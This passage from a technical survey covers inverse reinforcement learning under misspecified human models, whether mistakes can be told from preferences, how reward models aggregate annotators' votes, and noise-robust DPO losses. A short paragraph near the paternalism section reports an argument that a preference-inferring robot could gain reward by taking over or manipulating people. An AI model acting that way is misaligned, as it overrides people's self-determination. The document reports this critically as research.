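where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. That guarantees nothing useful, so the practical case rests on the experiments.

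In the first experiments, Hong and colleagues used three grids with lava, a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a farther goal worth 3, whose value the learner had to infer. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. As the bias grew, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally to the divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

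The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the machine had to infer the landing pad's position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and others were still learning to fly.

Ten people then played a simplified version of the game. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they travelled far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a network to imitate all ten players together and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then gradually changed the learner's model of the human from a near-perfect pilot to this network. The inferred position became more accurate as the model became more human, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

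Some improvement was inevitable, since the last model in the series was the correct one. The experiment does show that the reward error didn't jump along the way. But it tested only one path from one model to another, combined ten people into one pilot, and had the learner estimate just one number.

### Which errors each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which departures from each standard model of human behaviour make the learner go wrong, even with unlimited data. The weaker of their two standards of success requires the learned reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order. One of the models, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

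| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | None | None |
| Noisy-rational | Any, if the person's most frequent actions in every state are the best ones and they sometimes take each of the others | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

The noisy-rational model is clearly safer than assuming perfect choice, and a wrong β is harmless, which agrees with the result of Milli and colleagues. But even the weaker guarantee doesn't cover the short-sighted person at the start of this section, because they most often take the worse prize.

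The learner also has to know the person's discount factor and their beliefs about how actions lead to outcomes. A learner that is nearly right about these is not guaranteed to learn a reward function that leads to similar policies, contrary to what Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves this using a distance between reward functions, which is 0 when they rank policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in the opposite order and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. If the learner is wrong by any amount about the discount factor or the person's beliefs, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible.

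For example, suppose the dish-carrying robot can reach the kitchen directly or through the hall, and two reward functions are identical except that the second adds 990 units for entering the hall and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. For an owner with a discount factor of 0.99, the two changes cancel, because 1,000 units one step later are worth 990 now. The owner therefore behaves the same way under both reward functions. For a robot with a discount factor of 0.98, the later loss is worth only 980, so the second reward function makes the hall ten units more attractive. The robot can't tell from the owner's behaviour which reward function is right, so it can't tell which route to take.

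False beliefs about the world have a similar effect. Suppose the owner thinks the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to end up straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 3 for moving straight right and 0 for either diagonal. Another gives −3 for moving straight right and 3 for either diagonal. If the owner were right about the floor, both would average 1 per attempt, so this choice can't distinguish them. But a robot that never slips should step right under the first function and avoid doing so under the second.

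Skalse and Abate prove a third result, about small errors in the observed behaviour. Two people with weak, opposite preferences between routes behave almost identically, so a small error can reverse the inferred ranking. Excluding small reward functions doesn't solve this, because a large one can consist almost entirely of amounts that cancel out, like those in the hall.

They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring reward error by comparing parameters. Doubling every reward changes the parameters but not the ranking of policies, and two reward functions with tiny values can have nearly equal parameters but opposite rankings. They further object to Hong and colleagues' assumption of a single best-fitting reward function, since real problems rarely have one.

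The two sets of results are compatible. In the hall example, the extra 990 and 1,000 units have no effect on the owner's behaviour, so the likelihood is flat in that direction. Log-concavity therefore fails, and the encouraging theorem doesn't apply. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, behaviour depended on the only unknown number, so the likelihood had no such flat direction.

How accurate the model of human behavior must be therefore depends on how much else is unknown. If a designer has only a few weights to learn and each one visibly affects what people do, a roughly correct model may be enough. If the reward could be any function at all, even a tiny error in the model can be disastrous. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid the worst cases, as long as the true one is among them. A designer might reasonably exclude a household that values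 entering the hall at 990 units, but subtler cases are harder to rule out.

Even if the robot's model of the human is correct, the reward function it learns may not work in a new environment. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the remaining ambiguity about the reward function does no harm if the robot uses it in the environment where it learned it, but they can't guarantee that it will work elsewhere. The robot can safely start from a different place, but if the floor becomes slippery, differences between reward functions that the owner's behaviour never revealed may begin to matter.

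## Can a system tell a mistake from an unusual preference?

A designer who knows how someone errs can allow for it when interpreting their choices, but must first decide which choices are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no one can determine this from behaviour alone, even if they know what the person would do in every possible situation.

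### Why every reward function fits

The argument divides a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ describes what they want. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. What the person does is the result of applying the planner to the reward:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer sees only the policy $\pi$. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces $\pi$ regardless, so no reward function conflicts with the behaviour. Suppose the owner of the dish-carrying robot always walks around the rug. At least four explanations predict every trip perfectly:

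| What the owner wants | How the owner plans |
|---|---|
| A clean rug | Perfectly |
| A dirty rug | Perversely, always doing what serves their aims worst |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that no goal affects |
| To make exactly the movements they make | Greedily, one step at a time |

Watching the owner in other rooms doesn't show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to cover everything the owner does in every room. If people planned perfectly, an observer could learn more about the reward this way. A robot also can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

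### Why preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

For any explanation that fits, a few lines of code can reproduce the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The last two explanations in the table come close to this minimum, because a program can build either of them from the behaviour with a few extra lines.

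The sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to specify the strength of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so an explanation that matches one person's judgement contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. Their argument about the perverse planner is harder to rebut. Adding two minus signs turns a description of someone who wants a clean rug and plans perfectly into one of someone who wants a dirty rug and plans perversely, so the two explanations are about equally simple. The noisy-rational model has the same problem, because a person with β = 1 and reward $r$ makes exactly the same choices as one with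 β = −1 and reward $-r$. Designers avoid this problem by assuming that β is positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of claim a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply. People evidently make such assumptions about one another, since they often agree on who is being irrational.

More detailed evidence can help, but it needs interpreting too. In one example, a poker player with a strong hand calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want money and believe her cards will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and believe his confidence means he has the better hand. The rewards in these two cases are exact opposites. An observer who could see whether she was thinking about the cards or her opponent's manner could tell the cases apart, but only by already knowing what the parts of her thinking refer to.

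### Assuming particular biases

A designer can make the problem manageable by listing the ways people might err. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for random noise, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. With $k = 1$ and steps of a day, $100 now feels better than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days feels better than $100 in 30 (3.44 against 3.23). Someone who discounts this way plans to wait for the $110, but changes their mind on day 30, when they can have the $100 immediately.

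Such people behave differently depending on whether they foresee the change. In a small simulated town, a naive person sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated person takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The longer route is informative because someone who simply wanted doughnuts would have no reason to take it.

Evans and colleagues gave their system three trips by the same person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one reaching the café by the long route. The system inferred a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

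The researchers then asked 50 people, and 27 of them (54 per cent) thought the person preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show that most onlookers agree with the system. In another experiment, 120 people saw two trips suggesting that the person liked the café, then rated possible explanations of another trip. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. But when 71 other people explained a trip without that background, they more often mentioned simple preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing about a closer shop.

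These experiments test whether the system reasons like an onlooker. That is a sensible check if people share normative assumptions, but it can't show that the onlookers are right. The approach also depends on the designer's list of biases, and even a correct list may not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behaviour of people who discount non-exponentially generally isn't enough to identify the best policy for them.

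Telling a mistake from an unusual preference is easier in narrower problems. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make single yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, as when a doctor decides whether to treat a possible infection. The only unknown preference is how the person weighs a wrong yes against a wrong no. An observer can recover that trade-off exactly, even when the person decides imperfectly, and doing so is easier when the decisions are more uncertain.

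### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. They assumed throughout that a person plans the same way on similar tasks, and they needed a further assumption to rule out explanations like the perverse planner.

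In one version, the researchers already know what the person wants on some tasks. They train the network on those tasks, then keep it fixed and adjust the reward function on each new task until the network reproduces the person's behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar approach in economics. If a serving player values winning at 1 and losing at 0, researchers can infer the player's beliefs from their choices, given some restrictions on those beliefs.

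The other version assumes people are nearly optimal. The researchers first train the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjust the network and the reward functions together to fit the person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that added or subtracted reward. They simulated a perfect planner, a short-sighted one, two hyperbolic discounters, and people who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would lead. They also simulated a noisy version of each. Each score below is the reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

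| Method | Six people without noise | Six noisy people | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assume noisy rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learn the bias, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learn the bias, starting from a perfect planner | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learn the bias with neither | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Assume perfect planning, calculated exactly | 96 | 48 | 72 |

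Learning the bias worked better on average than either fixed assumption, but mostly because it worked for both noisy and noise-free people. A designer who knew which people were noisy and picked the matching assumption for each would have averaged 86 without learning their biases. Knowing some of the rewards helped further, mainly with noisy hyperbolic discounters.

The neural network was also an imprecise planner. When people's behavior contained no noise, replacing the network with an exact calculation that ignored their biases raised the score from 87 to 96. Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning the bias was much smaller than the loss from approximate planning, and that designers will need to combine data with what they already know about human biases.

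Without known rewards or a near-optimal starting point, the method learned almost nothing about what people wanted, but it predicted their behaviour well. On new maps, it predicted 72 per cent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near the optimum. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead one to expect this combination of accurate predictions and a useless reward function.

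The experiment used 8,000 demonstrations per simulated person, far more than anyone would give a household robot. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption behind both versions.

### People who are still learning what they like

Some apparent mistakes are experiments. A film fan may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, and a system that gives every choice equal weight will misread the early ones. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about the preferences of someone who is still learning what they like. The observer sees the person's choices but not how much they enjoyed them.

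In one of their models, the only assumption is that the person's average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the person by treating the person's latest choice as the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most one unit more than the upper limit on the person's total shortfall.

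Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee much more under this assumption. Someone who watches a thriller every night may like all genres equally or dislike every other genre, and their choices would look the same either way.

The other model assumes that the person makes noisy-rational choices based on their current estimate of each option's reward, and that these estimates converge on the truth. The observer counts how often the person has picked each option and sets

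$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p_t(a) - \text{average of } \log p_t\Big)$$

where $p_t(a)$ is the share of choices that went to option $a$, and the average runs over all the options. If the viewer has picked thrillers 60 per cent of the time and comedies 30 per cent, then with β = 1 the inferred gap is log 2, or about 0.7. Early experiments distort these shares less and less as choices accumulate. If the person learns fast enough, the observer's average error falls roughly tenfold for every hundredfold increase in the number of choices.

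The guarantee applies only if the observer knows β and the person has tried every option, and it is weak when the person rarely picks some of the options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also conjecture a guarantee about how closely the inferred reward reproduces the person's pattern of choices, but they haven't proved it.

Both models treat the final preference as the true one and earlier departures from it as errors. But a viewer who moves from comedies to thrillers may have discovered a lasting preference or changed their taste. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that the mathematical structure of learned rewards can't determine which of someone's changing preferences should count, because two situations can have the same structure and still require different answers.

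### When annotators disagree

The same ambiguity arises when a developer pools many people's judgements. A standard reward model assigns one score to each answer, so if 60 per cent of annotators prefer one answer and 40 per cent prefer another, it treats the smaller group's preference as a mistake.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tests this interpretation on HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators gave posts labels such as "hateful" or "offensive" and highlighted the words that justified their choice. If disagreement came from careless reading, annotators who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. Most pairs who disagreed highlighted substantially the same words, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. This doesn't rule out careless labelling, but it suggests that many annotators read the post in the same way and had different thresholds for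 the labels. On disputed posts, models trained on the data still predicted the majority label about 70 per cent of the time.

A minority answer does not always reflect a minority value. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences from answers with no opinion behind them and from opinions that people construct on the spot. To tell them apart, they suggest repeating a question later, rewording it and changing the order of the options. Someone with no opinion will often change their answer, which developers could then exclude or discount. Someone who prefers an answer in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak but real preference, which is worth keeping. But an annotator who always makes the same mistake, such as trusting a confident tone, would pass these tests.

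### How a reward model counts votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they followed and which biases they have. The researchers prove that a standard reward model combines answers across hidden contexts using a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of its rivals.

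For example, suppose students ask a chatbot how to pay for college. It can tell them about scholarships, about a grant for low-income students, or about both. The wealthier 60 per cent rank the scholarship answer first, the combined answer second and the grant answer third. The other 40 per cent rank the combined answer first, the grant answer second and the scholarship answer third.

Everyone prefers the combined answer to the grant answer, and 40 per cent prefer it to the scholarship answer, so its Borda count is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. In the last column below, the scholarship, combined and grant answers are assumed to be worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to a wealthier student and 0, 10 and 9 to a poorer one.

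| Answer | Borda count | Fitted reward | Rivals beaten by majority vote | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarships | 0.6 | 1.24 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.7 | 1.55 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Grant | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |

The fitted rewards follow the Borda count. The reward model ranks the combined answer first, although 60 per cent of students prefer the scholarship answer to either alternative. It also ranks the grant answer last, although that answer is worth six times as much as the scholarship answer on average.

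Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate. Training adjusts each answer's score until the model's predicted average win rate for it equals the actual one. Raising a score always raises the predicted win rate, so the two rankings must match. The proof assumes unlimited data, a score for each answer that can take any value, and comparisons that draw both answers from the same pool.

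The Borda count tends to favour compromises. Halpern and colleagues note that this protects people from answers they strongly object to, but can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. The result also depends on which answers are in the pool. If the pool contained four nearly identical versions of the scholarship answer, each would score 0.54 and the combined answer would score 0.52, even though no student had changed their mind.

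Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the wealthier students pretended to prefer the grant answer to the combined one, the combined answer's count would fall to 0.4 and the scholarship answer would win.

Developers sometimes change the voting rule unintentionally. According to Halpern and colleagues, many reduce evaluators' judgments of each pair to a majority label before training. The model then ranks answers by how many other answers they beat, so the scholarship answer wins. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related proof that RLHF respects majority preferences if only one evaluator labels each comparison.

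### What comparisons can't reveal

If hidden context only adds independent noise of the same kind to each answer's value, a standard reward model still ranks answers by their average value. The ranking can depart from that average when some people care much more than others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. People split 60–40 between the scholarship and grant answers whether poorer students need the grant slightly or desperately. The split depends on the size of each group, but under the noisy-rational model it would be taken as a measure of the reward gap between the two answers.

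Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single score. In one version, each answer $a$ has a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the probability that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version estimates the probability of each of several fixed reward levels. More data doesn't necessarily narrow the range, because it represents disagreement rather than a shortage of evidence.

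The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and hid which instruction applied to each comparison. They then gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content. The table includes the version with fixed reward levels. That version's cautious score for an answer is the reward that the answer has a 1 per cent chance of falling below.

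| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Identified the more helpful answer to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the cautious score, which penalises answers that do well by one standard and badly by another, reduced the preference for harmful answers. Learning a distribution wasn't enough by itself. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these reward models, so their effect on a chatbot's behaviour is unknown.

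A wide distribution can show a developer that people disagree about an answer, but not why. Siththaranjan and colleagues represent irrational choices and differences in values with the same hidden variable, so their method can't distinguish between the two. A cautious score also gives more weight to whoever dislikes an answer most. That would help the poorer students in the example, but the researchers warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

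Later work gives developers more control over how to combine preferences. *Differential Voting* (2026) designs training losses that correspond to different voting rules. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) models each annotator as a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions. The system can estimate a new annotator's weights from very few comparisons, then apply an explicit voting rule to everyone's preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to give groups influence in proportion to their size. These approaches let developers choose a voting rule deliberately instead of adopting one by accident, but developers still have to justify their choice.

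### The charge of paternalism

Correcting people's feedback lets someone else decide which of their preferences are real. A designer who sees doughnuts as a temptation will build a system that infers that people who choose doughnuts really want vegetables. The designer may also have missed the person's reasons. For example, a rater who rejects the cliff road described by Dandekar and colleagues may doubt that the car can handle it.

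Armstrong and Mindermann take the objection further, arguing that if a robot knows what someone wants and that they pursue it badly, it can earn more reward by taking over than by leaving them to decide. It can also earn more by manipulating the person into pursuing their own goals perfectly. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination or mental integrity, so it includes no penalty for doing this.

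Taking people's choices at face value isn't neutral either, because it relies on the normative assumption that people choose what is best for them. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system that infers a preference for smoking from this behaviour overrules what the person says they want. Every system has to make some normative assumption of this kind, but a designer can at least use one that the person accepts. The system would correct their choices only towards goals they endorse on reflection, which can include self-determination, and would let them reject the correction. It can also conclude that a choice was probably a mistake without taking the decision away from them.

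This reply depends on people having reasonably stable views about their own mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their values, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. A system that asks leading questions could therefore get people to agree to almost any correction. The reply also doesn't justify treating annotators as mistaken merely because they are outnumbered. If their answers come from different values, they would give the same answers after reflection.

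## How do language-model trainers correct for unreliable preference labels?

Language-model trainers usually work from a fixed set of comparisons, often with only one label per pair of answers. They can't ask raters which choices they would stand by on reflection, but they can change how much each label affects training.

Many methods of correcting for unreliable labels build on direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO defines an answer's reward as the rise in its log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant, and fits these rewards to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model.

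Let $u$ be the estimated reward of the answer the rater chose minus that of the answer they rejected. DPO and ordinary reward-model training both minimise $-\log\sigma(u)$, so the same corrections work for both.

### Label smoothing

The simplest assumption about errors is that a fixed share ε of the labels point the wrong way, scattered at random over the data. Label smoothing allows for this by using a target probability of 1 − ε for the rater's choice instead of 1, as *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes it. The loss mixes in a little of the opposite label:

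$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)$$

For a pair that raters always label the same way, this loss is lowest when σ(u) = 1 − ε, which means

$$u = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.1, the fitted gap can't exceed ln 9, or about 2.2. The plain loss has no such limit.

Label smoothing limits the model's confidence, but it barely reduces the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions. If the model scores the rejected answer five units higher than the preferred one, smoothing reduces the label's influence on training only from 0.99 to 0.89. Christiano and colleagues assumed a fixed chance that a person answers at random, which would reduce it to 0.11.

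Label smoothing treats every pair's label as equally uncertain. If several people have labelled each item, a trainer can instead use the share of annotators who chose each option as the target. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared the two approaches outside preference training. The model's predictions diverged further from the annotators' split with smoothing (0.47) than with the split as the target (0.36).

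### An unbiased correction

Randomly flipped labels make preferences look weaker than they are, and label smoothing makes them look weaker still. Suppose people truly prefer one answer 90 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2, and one label in ten then flips at random. Only 82 per cent of the labels now favour that answer, so plain training fits a gap of 1.5. Training with label smoothing fits a gap of 1.1.

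Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite label's loss instead of adding it:

$$L_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, let $A$ be the plain loss for the true label and $B$ the plain loss for its opposite. The observed label is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, so the average corrected loss is

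$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)A-\varepsilon B\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)B-\varepsilon A\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}=A$$

The terms in $B$ cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. On average, the trainer therefore minimises the loss that unflipped labels would have given. If a share $q$ of the observed labels favour an answer, the correction fits the model to a share of

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

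In the example, this is (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8, which recovers the original 90 per cent.

The correction fails when ε reaches one half, because the observed split is then 50–50 whatever people prefer, and the formula divides zero by zero. Below one half, the trainer needs more data as ε rises. For a simplified class of models, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². The trainer would need about 1.6 times as many as with clean labels at ε = 0.1, 25 times as many at 0.4 and 100 times as many at 0.45.

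Mistakes about ε also matter more when ε is high. If the true flip rate is 40 per cent, the observed share in the example is 58 per cent. A trainer who assumes a flip rate of 42 per cent calculates a true share of 100 per cent, which implies an infinite gap. At a true rate of 10 per cent, the same two-point mistake only raises the fitted gap from 2.2 to 2.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation noise.

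Trainers can't work out ε, the share of labels that are flipped, from the labels alone. If 82 per cent of labels favour one answer, the true preference could be 90 per cent with 10 per cent of labels flipped, or 82 per cent with none flipped. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the trainer knows ε, and in practice they try several values.

Dividing by 1 − 2ε also increases each label's effect on training. The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every label's weight in the gradient, or 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4, and this added weight doesn't shrink as the gap between the two responses' scores grows. A wrong label therefore does more damage than in plain training, and the method relies on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh it. For a pair with a single label, the loss has no minimum. The proofs avoid this by limiting the size of the model's parameters.

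The correction also amplifies systematic bias. When 60 per cent of raters pick the longer of two equally good answers, the unbiased loss with ε = 0.1 raises the longer answer's undeserved advantage from 0.41 units to 0.51, because it treats any imbalance in the labels as a real preference weakened by noise. Smoothing reduces the advantage to 0.32 but also shrinks genuine preferences.

When raters' accuracy depends on which side the better answer is on, a trainer can even out the error rate by randomly swapping the recorded order of each pair. Suppose raters never err when the better answer is on the left, but err one time in five when it is on the right. If better answers appear equally often on each side, random swapping produces an error rate of one in ten on both sides. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this result.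 Swapping doesn't correct length bias, because changing an answer's position doesn't change its length.

### Do these losses help with real human errors?

Researchers usually test these methods by reversing labels at random. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) both compare the two losses with plain DPO. Higher scores in the table are better. The film-review scores come from an automatic classifier that served as the true reward. In the other rows, AI judges compared the answers. On Qu and colleagues' scale, a score of 1 means that a method does as well as plain DPO.

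| Task and labels | Plain DPO | Label smoothing | Unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 40% flips (Ray Chowdhury and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Instructions, 30% flips, Llama-2-7B (Zhu and colleagues) | 56.8% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| Instructions, 30% flips, Qwen3-4B (Zhu and colleagues) | 46.3% | 46.9% | 50.4% |
| Summaries, 30% flips (Qu and colleagues) | 1 | 0.76 | 1.41 |
| Dialogue, 30% flips (Qu and colleagues) | 1 | 0.79 | 1.33 |
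| Dialogue, no added flips, GPT-2 large (Ray Chowdhury and colleagues) | +22.2% | +18.3% | +24.3% |
| Dialogue, no added flips, Llama-2-7B (Ray Chowdhury and colleagues) | +45.8% | +39.2% | +51.2% |

The unbiased loss beat plain DPO in every row. Label smoothing helped in Zhu and colleagues' experiments and hurt in the rest, and it is unclear why. Smoothing keeps gaps small, which might help a model that would otherwise memorise wrong labels but hold back one that has had little training, such as Qu and colleagues' model, which made only one pass through the data. The training method may matter too. On the film reviews, smoothing helped when Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning. The score was 0.87 with smoothing, 0.78 without a correction and 0.94 with the unbiased loss.

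Only the last two rows use human labels as the raters gave them. In those rows, the unbiased loss improved the win rate over the starting model by about two and five percentage points more than plain DPO did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers chose ε = 0.1 as the best value for the unbiased loss, then used the same value for smoothing, and they report no margin of error.

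The artificial flips are a favourable test for the unbiased loss because they have exactly the pattern it assumes. Human errors are more common on close calls, and Zhu and colleagues imitated this by making flips more likely when the two answers were closer in reward. Dr.DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly, and with these flips its advantage over plain DPO fell from 8.4 to 5.0 percentage points. One would expect a smaller advantage, because such errors follow the noisy-rational model with a lower β, which plain DPO already allows for.

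Adding flipped labels does not always make training worse. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) reports that performance sometimes improved as noise was added, perhaps because the noise kept the model from fitting accidental patterns in the data. A method that does well under artificial flips may therefore do less to correct errors than the test suggests.

### Giving some labels more weight than others

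Other methods vary the weight of each label, so that doubtful ones affect training less. Qu and colleagues derive what the weights would have to be. Suppose a share $q$ of labels favour the better answer, but a share η would do so if raters made no mistakes. Weighted training recovers the right gap if

$$\frac{\text{weight of labels for the better answer}}{\text{weight of labels for the worse answer}}=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\times\frac{1-q}{q}$$

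If nine in ten labels should favour the better answer but only one in four does, labels for the better answer need 27 times as much weight as labels for the worse one. Weighting can therefore correct even a bias that most raters share. But the formula requires η, the proportion of labels that should favour the better answer. The trainer hoped to learn this from the labels, and so has to estimate it from something else.

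Trainers can use the partly trained model to decide how much each label counts. The simplest version weights each label by $\sigma(u)$, the probability that the model assigns to the rater's choice. Qu and colleagues instead use $\sigma(au+b)$, with a small network choosing $a$ and $b$ for each pair of answers. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, then train the network to choose weights that lead the model to prefer the same answer for both wordings. On summaries with 20 per cent of labels flipped, correct labels received an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. On dialogue with 40 per cent flipped, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

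Zhu and colleagues vary the weight within an answer, since a rejected answer may contain mostly sound text. Their example is a reply that names Sydney as Australia's capital because it is the largest city. The mistake is in the choice of capital, and much of the remaining wording is harmless. At each position $t$, their method compares how highly the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected words rank within the batch:

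$$w_t=1.5\,\exp\big(-0.3\,(F_{\text{rejected},t}-F_{\text{chosen},t})\big)$$

Each rank $F$ runs from 0 to 1, so the weight falls when the rejected word is more plausible under the model than the chosen one. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the method reached a 67.6 per cent win rate on Llama-2-7B, compared with 62.1 per cent for the unbiased loss. However, the weights only range from about 1.1 to 2.0, so they raise the influence of every word, and some of the gain could come from this rescaling.

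Using the model's own predictions to judge labels works when errors are random, because a random flip contradicts what the model has learned from other pairs. If errors follow a pattern, the model can learn the pattern and then treat the wrong labels as reliable. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested this by flipping labels according to length, so that they favoured shorter answers. Once the flip rate reached 20 per cent, Dr.DPO did worse than plain DPO. Checking for consistency across rewordings may not help either, because a model that always favours short answers is consistent.

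### An AI judge of bias

Horter and colleagues rely on a second model. An AI judge estimates the probability $D$ that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the trainer sets β for that label to

$$\beta=\sigma\big(k(\theta-D)\big)$$

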